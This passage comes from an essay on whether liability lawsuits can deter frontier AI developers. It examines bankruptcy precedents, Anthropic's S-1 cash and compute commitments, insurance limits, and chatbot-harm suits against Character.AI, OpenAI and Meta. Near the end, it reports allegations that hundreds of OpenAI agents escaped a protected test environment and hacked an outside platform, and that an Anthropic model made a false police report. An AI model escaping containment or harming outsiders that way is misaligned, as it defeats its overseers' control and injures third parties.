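Purdue's owners had the power to empty the company and a reason to do it, since claimants could take any money left inside. If owners can do this freely, collectible assets shrink as the danger grows, and a threat that looked adequate when the firm chose its precautions is much weaker by the time anyone sues. Johns-Manville, by contrast, filed for bankruptcy while it still had assets, and its shareholders lost most of the company to the trust. Its shares were publicly traded, and no single family could vote to pay itself the company's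 money. Frontier developers that lose money have few profits to pay out, so for now their owners mostly can't do what Purdue's did. They could if the developers became very profitable before the harm came to light.

Delay weakens deterrence even when the company can pay. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar due in 30 years is worth about 13 cents today, and the manager who made the decision will probably have retired by then. Asbestos is the extreme case of delay. More than 40 years after Johns-Manville's bankruptcy, new filings rose by 1% in 2024 and the average payment per resolved claim rose by 12%, according to Mondaq's *Snapshot of Recent Trends in Asbestos Litigation* (2025).

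Cases arising from sudden disasters can move much faster. Equipment owned by the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric started the fire that destroyed the town of Paradise in November 2018. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, and by July 2020 it had a plan to fund a victims' trust with cash and shares nominally worth $13.5 billion. Victims eventually received about 70% of their approved claims. The cause was plain, and a utility's customers can't easily leave. An AI system that shut down a power grid might produce claims as quickly, but the developer's customers could go elsewhere. Cases over harm that builds up slowly, such as damage to users' mental health, would look more like the opioid cases.

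The business usually survives bankruptcy. Knoa sells OxyContin under a court order that restricts its marketing, and Johns Manville gave up asbestos and kept its name. This is good for claimants, because a working company is worth more than its parts, and it need not weaken deterrence as long as the old owners lose their stake. But owners sometimes keep their stake. USG, which makes wallboard, entered bankruptcy over asbestos in 2001 and left it in 2006, after a housing boom, with its shareholders still holding their shares. It had put about $4 billion into a trust that at first paid 45% of each claim's value. Owners who expect an outcome like USG's have much less to fear than the total loss that Evans and Gilpatric assume. If a frontier developer were sold in bankruptcy, its models would presumably pass to the new owners with the rest of the business, so the sale alone would not end the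 risk.

### Why this record is a poor sample

Most of these defendants sold ordinary products for decades before they were sued. They had factories, steady customers and old insurance policies, bought before insurers understood the danger, that paid for much of the compensation. A young software company might have none of these. The record also contains only companies that caused harm, or that juries thought had, so a manufacturer that dropped asbestos early because it feared lawsuits would not appear in RAND's tables.

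The larger problem is that the figures measure payments, while deterrence concerns how much care firms take. Asbestos makers made their most important safety decisions in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s. An injured insulation worker had little prospect of winning a product liability suit against them until a federal appeals court upheld such a claim in *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973. Trusts later paid claims, but the managers who made those decisions had hardly any liability to consider, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a firm does when it knows it could lose everything.

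Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada in 2020, while most of the talc claims against it were unpaid. It blamed falling demand and misinformation about the product's safety. If the lawsuits were behind the decision, they changed the company's conduct before it had paid much of what claimants were asking for, but decades after the first customers were exposed.

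## What frontier developers could actually pay

Until recently, outsiders could only estimate how much a leading AI developer could pay claimants. Trout, for example, had to rely on valuations from early 2025. Anthropic provided better figures for itself in October 2026, when it published its S-1, the registration statement a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. An S-1 contains the company's accounts, its main contracts and a long list of risks.

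### Anthropic's cash

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its November flotation, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The flotation raised about $81.3 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026), but some of that went to existing shareholders who were selling their own shares. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they were to sell about 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer. Anthropic then enlarged the offer to 980 million shares at $83 each (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). If the existing shareholders sold no more than planned, they received about $2 billion and Anthropic about $79 billion before fees, which would give it roughly $210 billion in total.

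The accounts also show a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz points out that this was a non-cash loss. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and when the shares rose in value, the company had to record the resulting increase in the notes' value as a loss. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals about eight days of that quarter's revenue.

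### The $72 billion maximum, a year later

When Judge Alsup certified the class in July 2025, Anthropic had raised $17.2 billion in total, and its most recent valuation was $61.5 billion, less than the theoretical maximum penalty of $72.4 billion. Seven weeks later, investors put in another $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

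| | Firm value | Cash | Maximum as a share of firm value | Does the maximum exceed firm value? | Does it exceed cash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $61.5bn | Under $17.2bn | 118% | Yes | Yes |
| September 2025 | $183bn | Under about $30bn | 40% | No | Yes |
| November 2026 | $1.5tn | About $210bn | 5% | No | No |

The law and the number of books were the same on all three dates. The settlement may have contributed to the first jump in value, because the parties announced it a week before the new valuation and the buyers knew the threat was almost gone.

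Growth has also raised the point at which marginal deterrence disappears. At $150,000 a work, it would have taken about 115,000 works to exhaust Anthropic's cash in July 2025, and 1.4 million in November 2026.

Trout asked whether developers could pay $20 billion and found Anthropic a doubtful case. Anthropic now has $200 billion in cash. On paper, it could also pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion, but not for the hypothetical $500 billion accident. In that example, even under a negligence rule, the $3 billion safety programme was worth buying only if the firm had at least $300 billion at stake, which is more than Anthropic's cash. That cash would cover about 1% of the losses from a pandemic that cost $16 trillion.

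### Bills that stay when customers leave

Anthropic needs most of its cash for computing. It rents chips, buildings and power under contracts that run for up to 20 years. It owns little of the equipment it uses, and spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

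In November Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, and it expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Before that, Mowshowitz had counted roughly $800 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, had counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with chip leases. The first version of the S-1 left the total blank, so analysts had to add up partly overlapping figures.

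Some of these commitments are much harder for Anthropic to exit than others. It must pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon a combined total of at least $269 billion over the next seven to ten years, however little capacity it uses, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. By contrast, either side can cancel Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. These terms come from Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

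About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and much of it comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. If an accident drove away a third of these customers, revenue would fall within weeks while its largest bills stayed the same.

Anthropic's backers have promised more money, but much of it depends on the business doing well, so Anthropic could not count on the money to pay claimants after a disaster. Google will provide up to $20 billion on request through 2030, but can defer the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will add up to $15 billion as computing capacity comes online.

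Even without a disaster, the cash may be gone by the time a court reaches a judgment. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895 billion is about $90 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, and it also has to cover salaries and other expenses. Anthropic expects growth to close that gap. If growth falls short, Anthropic will have to draw on the $210 billion, and people whose injuries take ten years to discover would be suing a much poorer company.

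### Who gets paid first

If Anthropic became insolvent, the US bankruptcy code would decide the order of payment.

| Order | Creditors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the queue | Those with a right to particular property | Lenders with collateral, owners of leased chips, partners who can cancel one debt against another |
| First | The costs of the bankruptcy, then some wages and taxes | Lawyers, and computing the company buys after it files |
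| Next, in proportion to what each is owed | Ordinary unsecured creditors | Injured people, copyright owners, suppliers claiming for broken contracts |
| Later, in a liquidation | Fines and punitive damages | Penalties owed to a state |
| Last | Shareholders | Founders, staff and people who bought shares in the flotation |

In bankruptcy, people with injury claims have no priority over a cloud company with an unpaid bill. If the bankrupt company abandons a contract, the supplier can also claim for its losses alongside everyone else.

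Suppose a developer has $200 billion in cash and one of its systems does $150 billion of damage. If its customers stay, it can pay the victims in full. But suppose they leave, the company files for bankruptcy, and its computing suppliers claim $200 billion for payments they will never receive. The victims and suppliers then have $350 billion in claims on $200 billion in cash, and the victims collect about $86 billion, or 57 cents on the dollar. A company can therefore be in case B even if it had more cash than the harm it caused.

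The actual dilution could be smaller. Suppliers generally have to subtract from their claims whatever they earn by reselling the capacity, and in 2026 computing was scarce enough that they could probably resell most of it. The Bankruptcy Code also caps a landlord's claim for future rent on a building, usually at one to three years' rent, though no such cap applies to chips. But an accident bad enough to ruin a leading developer might reduce demand for all developers' AI, and suppliers would struggle to find other buyers.

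Some partners would do better than the victims. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of old loans to Anthropic, which it can choose to deduct from what it owes Anthropic under other contracts. Bankruptcy law usually allows this, so Amazon could recover that money in full while others waited for a share. Any claim it had for unpaid minimum payments would rank equally with the victims' claims, and its shares would rank below them.

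Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. At that rate, $1 billion of notes left unpaid for five years would become a claim of about $1.56 billion. Other chips belong to a separate company that bought them from Google and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Claimants could not seize those chips, because Anthropic doesn't own them. Anthropic has also arranged a bank credit line, which was expected to pass $10 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic credit line could exceed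 $10 billion ahead of IPO*. The banks would have first claim on any collateral they took.

In a liquidation, a penalty ranks behind ordinary claims to the extent that it exceeds the claimant's actual loss. A court might apply that rule to most of a $150,000 award for a book that sells for $30, although it could also decide that statutory damages are a form of compensation. If the rule did apply, injured people would be paid before copyright owners collected anything beyond their actual losses.

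Now that the company is public, people who bought its shares can also sue if it misled them about its risks. They would probably do so after a disaster, at the same time as the victims. In bankruptcy, their claims rank with the shares they bought, below the victims' claims, so they don't reduce what the victims recover. But while the company is still solvent, both groups compete for the same cash.

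At the flotation price, cash made up only about 14% of Anthropic's value, and most of the rest would disappear if the business failed. A bankruptcy court could sell the models and the code, but a model loses value within months as rivals release better ones, and the researchers who could improve it would be free to leave. The buyer would also have to obtain the computing power to run it. Anthropic's owners would lose well over a trillion dollars in such a collapse, and very little of it would reach the people the company had harmed.

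### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Much less information is available about OpenAI, which had not gone public when Anthropic did. Investors valued it at $852 billion when it raised $122 billion in March 2026, almost three times its value in Trout's study. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic overtook it two months later, at $965 billion. In 2025 OpenAI took in about $13 billion and spent about $8 billion more than it earned.

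Claimants could not have reached all of the $122 billion that month, because Amazon had made $35 billion of its promised $50 billion conditional on later events. A $72 billion judgment would have been about 8% of OpenAI's value and might have taken most of its cash. OpenAI has also announced computing plans on a scale similar to Anthropic's, so its victims would probably have to share its assets with the same kinds of supplier.

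Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and ended the year with about $127 billion in cash and securities. It also owns most of its data centres, which a court could order sold. One year's profit would cover $125 billion of damage caused by a Google model, and Alphabet could pay for a $500 billion accident over several years, much as the cigarette makers paid the states. An AI accident would threaten only part of Alphabet's income, since people would probably go on using its search engine. Claimants could therefore collect from its future profits, while Anthropic's claimants probably could not collect from Anthropic's.

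The $25 billion penalty in Meta's New Mexico judgment equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta could lose an appeal and pay it without putting its survival in doubt. It is very hard to imagine Anthropic doing the same with a judgment of that size in 2025.

But these companies are also spending heavily on AI. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its expansion in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Borrowing that much would hardly affect its ability to pay a $25 billion judgment, but it would matter in the $500 billion accident, where lenders and victims would be competing for the company's assets.

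### What insurers would pay

Insurance could add to what a developer can pay, but so far it adds little. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover certain losses of other parties without a cap, so some people it never dealt with could have a claim on the same money.

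In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon. Another of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, but the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic paid the authors. Trout estimates that insurers might cover one company for up to $20 billion if they chose to, but OpenAI had at most 1.5% of that.

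Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can cover a large loss at one client with the premiums of many others, as long as the losses are unrelated. If thousands of companies use the same model and it fails, they all claim at once.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators to let them use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them. Most of these clauses affect businesses that use AI, but they matter to developers too. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and the clinic's policy excludes AI, both the patient and the clinic have a stronger reason to sue the developer.

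Anthropic warned in its S-1 that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that insurers might also lack the expertise to cover one (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*), and that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

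Companies list every danger they can think of in an S-1 because shareholders can sue over risks it leaves out, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is stronger evidence that Anthropic's managers know the company could cause more harm than it and its insurers could pay for. Shavell's model predicts that companies in that situation take too little care. Anthropic also listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," the worst of which would leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit.

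According to the Financial Times, OpenAI considered insuring itself, either by setting aside investors' money or by creating a captive, an insurance company that covers only its owner. Neither would increase OpenAI's total assets, since all the money would come from OpenAI. A captive could still help victims if the law kept its funds out of reach of the owner's other creditors. If the developer with $200 billion in the example put $50 billion in a captive that could pay only victims, victims would have $100 billion of unpaid claims against the other $150 billion. They would collect another $50 billion from that, for a total of $100 billion instead of $86 billion. The suppliers would lose the difference, so they would probably want a say in how much the developer put in the captive.

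## What developers did after being sued

If the threat of damages makes developers more careful, their products should show some change. The best evidence on this so far comes from lawsuits over what chatbots told their users. These suits reached the companies within months of the injuries, whereas asbestos suits took decades, and the companies changed their products publicly.

### The cases against OpenAI

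*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, filed four more complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after filing a dozen in California with other lawyers. California's courts are handling many of them together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the state's version of multidistrict litigation. The plaintiffs want compensation for deaths and injuries they blame on ChatGPT, and some also want court orders.

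Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 in a ten-count suit that relies on consumer-protection law and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In September the state also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The claim against Altman matters for deterrence because limited liability shields shareholders from a company's debts but does not protect a manager from a judgment for his own wrongdoing. Coffee thought that corporate fines often do not punish the person who made the decision. A personal judgment would, unless the company or its insurer could pay it.

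Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in a separate state court. They allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while it encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and collected children's data without proper consent. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

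The eight states have about 24 million residents. At the top rate, penalties for 17.1 million violations would exceed the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March. The New Mexico jury that found Meta liable counted 43 million violations in a state with far fewer residents, so the theoretical maximum penalty could well exceed OpenAI's value.

The day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. They sought to represent other minors, and no court had yet decided whether they could.

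Press accounts of the October filings mention no award or settlement in any of these cases, though OpenAI could have paid individual families confidentially. If OpenAI lost all 16 of Tech Justice Law's injury cases at $50 million each, it would owe $800 million, less than 0.1% of its March valuation. The state suits could become case A. None of these suits tests case B, where the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

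### Three changes and their dates

| Company | Harm | First suit over it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | Some protections for teenagers the same day; no open-ended chat for under-18s from November 2025 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls in September 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2021 and 2022 | August 2024 | Bought print books from early 2024 |

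Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, is not a frontier developer, but families sued it before they sued OpenAI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The same day, Character.AI announced changes to the model that minors used and a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline. The *New York Times* was about to publish a story on the death, and the company said it had been working on safety for six months. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

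The strictest measure came in late October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for anyone under 18. By then a judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case and more families had sued. But the Federal Trade Commission had also ordered the company to explain how it protected children, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to bar minors from such products. The company cited questions from reporters and regulators as its reasons and didn't mention the lawsuits. The omission is only weak evidence against the lawsuits' influence, since few defendants would credit the people suing them. The ban was also fairly cheap, because by the company's account minors made up less than 10% of its users.

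*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Garcia has since settled. The parties have not published the terms, so outsiders cannot compare what Character.AI paid with what the ban cost it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The operational problems alone were probably enough to bankrupt it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on press reports of the chief executive's sworn declaration, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff between January and August. That is about $9.5 million a month, and revenue had never passed $5.3 million a month, so the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued it.

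Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt and a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bid covers only a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*), so another buyer might pay for the rest. Still, investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that also took the founders and dozens of staff, and press reports at the time said that much of the money went to buying out shareholders. There is no sign that anyone designed the deal to avoid claims, but it had some of the same effect as the Sacklers' withdrawals, because money that could have paid claimants left the company after the harm and before the first suit. Google was also a defendant, however, so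 claimants could pursue its money in a way they could not pursue a departing investor's.

Damages do little to deter a company that expects to sell or close within weeks. Dozens of state attorneys general evidently saw this problem and told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy.

OpenAI acted faster after being sued. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued on 26 August. They asked for damages, age checks, parental controls and audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI said the same day that it would introduce parental controls, and launched them 34 days later.

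I suspect the suit brought forward features that OpenAI would have released anyway, and perhaps made them stricter. Those dates alone suggest that the lawsuit was the cause, but OpenAI was already working on related features. It had added reminders to take a break from ChatGPT three weeks before the Raines sued. Thirty-four days is also a short time to design and test a product for many millions of users. The lawsuit was not the only outside pressure. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to warn them about harm to children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI the same kind of order it sent Character.AI, and Raine's father testified to the Senate five days later.

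A safety announcement soon after a lawsuit is more likely to be a coincidence than it looks, because companies release features all the time. If a developer announces some protection for teenagers every three months on average, at random, there is about a 31% chance that at least one announcement falls in the 34 days after any given lawsuit. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI promised the feature they had asked for, which is harder to attribute to chance.

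OpenAI added a package called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, two months after Florida sued. When the eight states sued in October, the company responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Because features like these are useful in court as well as to families, a company has reason to choose protections that a jury can easily see, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

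A lawsuit could also discourage safety fixes if plaintiffs can use them as evidence. For that reason, most American courts do not let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove earlier fault. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict liability claims over defective products. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk more injuries and lawsuits by withholding a fix just to keep it out of evidence. OpenAI's quick response fits that view.

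### The shift to bought books

Anthropic began looking for books it could acquire lawfully in early 2024, some months before the authors sued it. Their lawsuit therefore can't have prompted the search, but earlier ones could have. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta in the summer of 2023, and music publishers had sued Anthropic that October over song lyrics. The effect of lawsuits against other companies matters most for deterrence, because the aim is for companies to take care before they are sued themselves.

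The court record offers better evidence here than in the chatbot cases because Judge Alsup recorded a motive, "legal reasons". But Anthropic's circumstances had also changed. It could barely have afforded the books in 2021, and by 2024 it had raised billions. Press coverage of Books3 had made the use of pirate collections widely known, and large investors may have asked questions. Anthropic also kept the pirated files. It had little to gain in court from deleting them, since that would not have cancelled its liability for copying them.

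Other developers behaved differently. OpenAI's lawyers said it stopped training on two collections of books in 2021 and deleted them in 2022 because it no longer used them. No author had sued by then. Meta looked into licences in 2023, gave up on them and used pirate libraries. The authors suing Meta said it downloaded many terabytes from another pirate site in 2024, after they had filed their case. If that is right, OpenAI stopped before the first suit, Meta continued after its own, and the third developer stopped after its rivals were sued. All three faced nearly the same legal threat, so the threat alone can't explain the differences.

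### Meta's settlement with the states

The nearest precedent for the state suits against OpenAI is the suit a coalition of states filed against Meta in October 2023. The states alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to hook children and had misled the public about the dangers. Trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement still needed a federal judge's approval when the states announced it.

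The terms depend partly on Meta's competitors, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| | Meta alone | If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | At least $12.2bn | Up to $17.1bn |
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours, for five years | One hour, for ten years |
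| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |

Only a parent can lift the time limits, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta must also hide "like" counts from teenagers, silence notifications during school hours, answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and stop making misleading statements about safety. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy.

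An independent auditor will check compliance for five years, with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote a specialist who expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the states will learn whether the limits work, but other companies, parents and researchers may not.

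The money was manageable for Meta. The states will receive it over ten years, and if the instalments are equal, the minimum is worth about $9.4 billion today at a 5% discount rate. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. Newsday puts the settlement at $18 billion, which probably includes the $459 million Meta paid over older privacy claims, and reports that Meta's shares rose about 1% that day. The rise suggests investors had expected something at least as bad, but it doesn't mean they had thought the threat was small.

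In July, Meta told the court that four of the states were seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Says States Seeking $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026). The maximum payment of $17.1 billion is 1.2% of that, close to the ratios for Facebook's facial recognition case and the Anthropic case. The true ratio is lower because the payment also settles the claims of dozens of other states, whose demands are not included in the $1.4 trillion.

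If its rivals accepted similar terms, Meta would pay up to $4.9 billion more and have to impose stricter limits on its own users. Yet Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. This may be public relations, but it could also mean that Meta would lose more than $4.9 billion if teenagers moved to less restricted apps. Friedman makes the same point about competition between AI developers. The states reduced that problem by tying part of Meta's obligations to whether its rivals accepted similar terms.

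James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". He also mentioned the evidence coming out at trial and a bill pending in California, so even he gave three causes. The resulting change in Meta's conduct came in 2026, years after it designed the features in question. Meta had introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, but the states still went to trial because they thought the company had done too little.

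Meta could afford to fight for three years. A developer with less cash might agree to conduct terms sooner in return for a smaller payment, or might resist them harder if they threatened its growth. Nine states, counting Florida, are suing OpenAI, which gives them less leverage than the more than forty that sued Meta.

### Suits that pull in opposite directions

In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, seeks court orders but no damages. The plaintiffs allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected test environment and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also cite a false report to the Philadelphia police, which the press has attributed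 to an Anthropic model, and an AI agent's access to an Australian government health database.

California law does not let private plaintiffs claim damages under the statute the groups rely on, so the developers' assets hardly matter. The groups also quote a filing from earlier the same week in which Anthropic warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Two months earlier, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's company and Google, alleging that the four had agreed to slow down AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together for safety, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this is an illegal agreement between competitors that makes their subscriptions worth less, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026).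 They don't object to any company slowing down on its own, and their lead lawyer argues that private deals between the companies would make AI more dangerous.

If an agreement among developers to slow down broke antitrust law, the damages would be tripled, and each developer could owe the whole sum. Suppose the slowdown made 50 million paid subscriptions each worth $1 a month less. Subscribers would lose $600 million a year, and the developers would owe $1.8 billion for each year. They could pay that, so the threat is real. People whom a slowdown would spare from a disaster have no claim today, and after a $500 billion disaster they could collect only what the developer had left. A developer that compares its legal risks in money may therefore see more danger in agreeing with its rivals to slow down than in racing them.

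It is too early to tell whether the suit has had that effect. Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption. A court order against all five developers would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a judge are not agreeing among themselves. Meta's settlement points to another route, in which each competitor makes its own deal with the states and the terms tighten as more competitors join.

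### What these timelines can show

Three episodes are too few to measure the effect of lawsuits. More fundamentally, the same event often leads to a lawsuit, news coverage and letters from regulators, so when a company changes its product after a teenager dies, nobody can isolate the lawsuit's effect. It is also unclear whether the new precautions reduced harm. Character.AI took more care by imposing its ban, but teenagers may have moved to another app.

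The amount of a confidential settlement cannot deter developers who never learn it, although lawyers who work on many such cases will have some idea of the sum. YouTube, for example, settled a suit over social media harm on undisclosed terms in June 2026, a month before trial (Patton (2026), in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*).

Even so, companies changed their products long before any court had awarded damages, and in response to suits that were tiny beside their value. Expected payments alone can't account for that. Publicity, pressure from regulators and fear of many more suits probably had more influence, and a lawsuit can add to all three. This is encouraging for harms with victims the public can name, but it is weak evidence that lawsuits would deter a developer from running a one-in-a-hundred risk of a disaster that has not happened yet,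 when nobody has been harmed who could sue or attract press coverage.

Better data would help, and some already exists. OpenAI's internal records would show when work on parental controls began, who asked for it and what reason they gave. The lawyers in proceeding No. 5431 can demand these records, and the public will see them if judges refuse to seal them. A reporting rule for AI developers, like the Texas one for malpractice insurers, could make the amounts paid public while keeping victims' names private.

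To show whether harm changed after a suit, a measure would need to start before the suit and use the same method afterwards. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. That single estimate can't show a change, but monthly estimates going back to 2023 might, especially if they also covered how ChatGPT had replied.

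A comparison group would be the most valuable addition. Researchers could record when each large chatbot introduced parental controls or age checks, and compare the companies that families had sued with those they had not. If both groups made the change at the same time, regulators or the press are the more likely cause. But Anthropic's purchase of books suggests that companies watch each other's lawsuits, so a company that nobody has sued may also be reacting to the threat. The comparison would then understate the effect of lawsuits.

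## Natural experiments on bankruptcy, bonds and insurance

Nobody can isolate the effect of the chatbot lawsuits. In other industries, economists can sometimes measure the effect of liability by studying a court ruling or statute that changed the potential losses of some firms but not of similar ones. They compare how much each group's behaviour changed and attribute the difference to the new rule. This inference depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

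Most of the useful cases involve pollution from chemical plants, oil wells and petrol stations, because many American factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987.

### Moving the risk to a firm with little to lose

A company whose product may cause cancer decades later can avoid much of the liability by leaving the dangerous work to small firms with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins published an early test of whether companies do this in 1990. They examined whether the number of small firms had grown faster in industries that exposed more of their workers to carcinogens. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

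This study doesn't rest on a sharp legal change, because liability for slow-acting hazards grew gradually. Hazardous industries also differ from safe ones in many other ways. Federal workplace and pollution rules arrived in the early 1970s, and if inspectors were more lenient with small firms, that alone could have produced the same pattern. The study counts firms and doesn't measure harm, so it is evidence that companies shift risk between firms, but not that anyone was hurt as a result.

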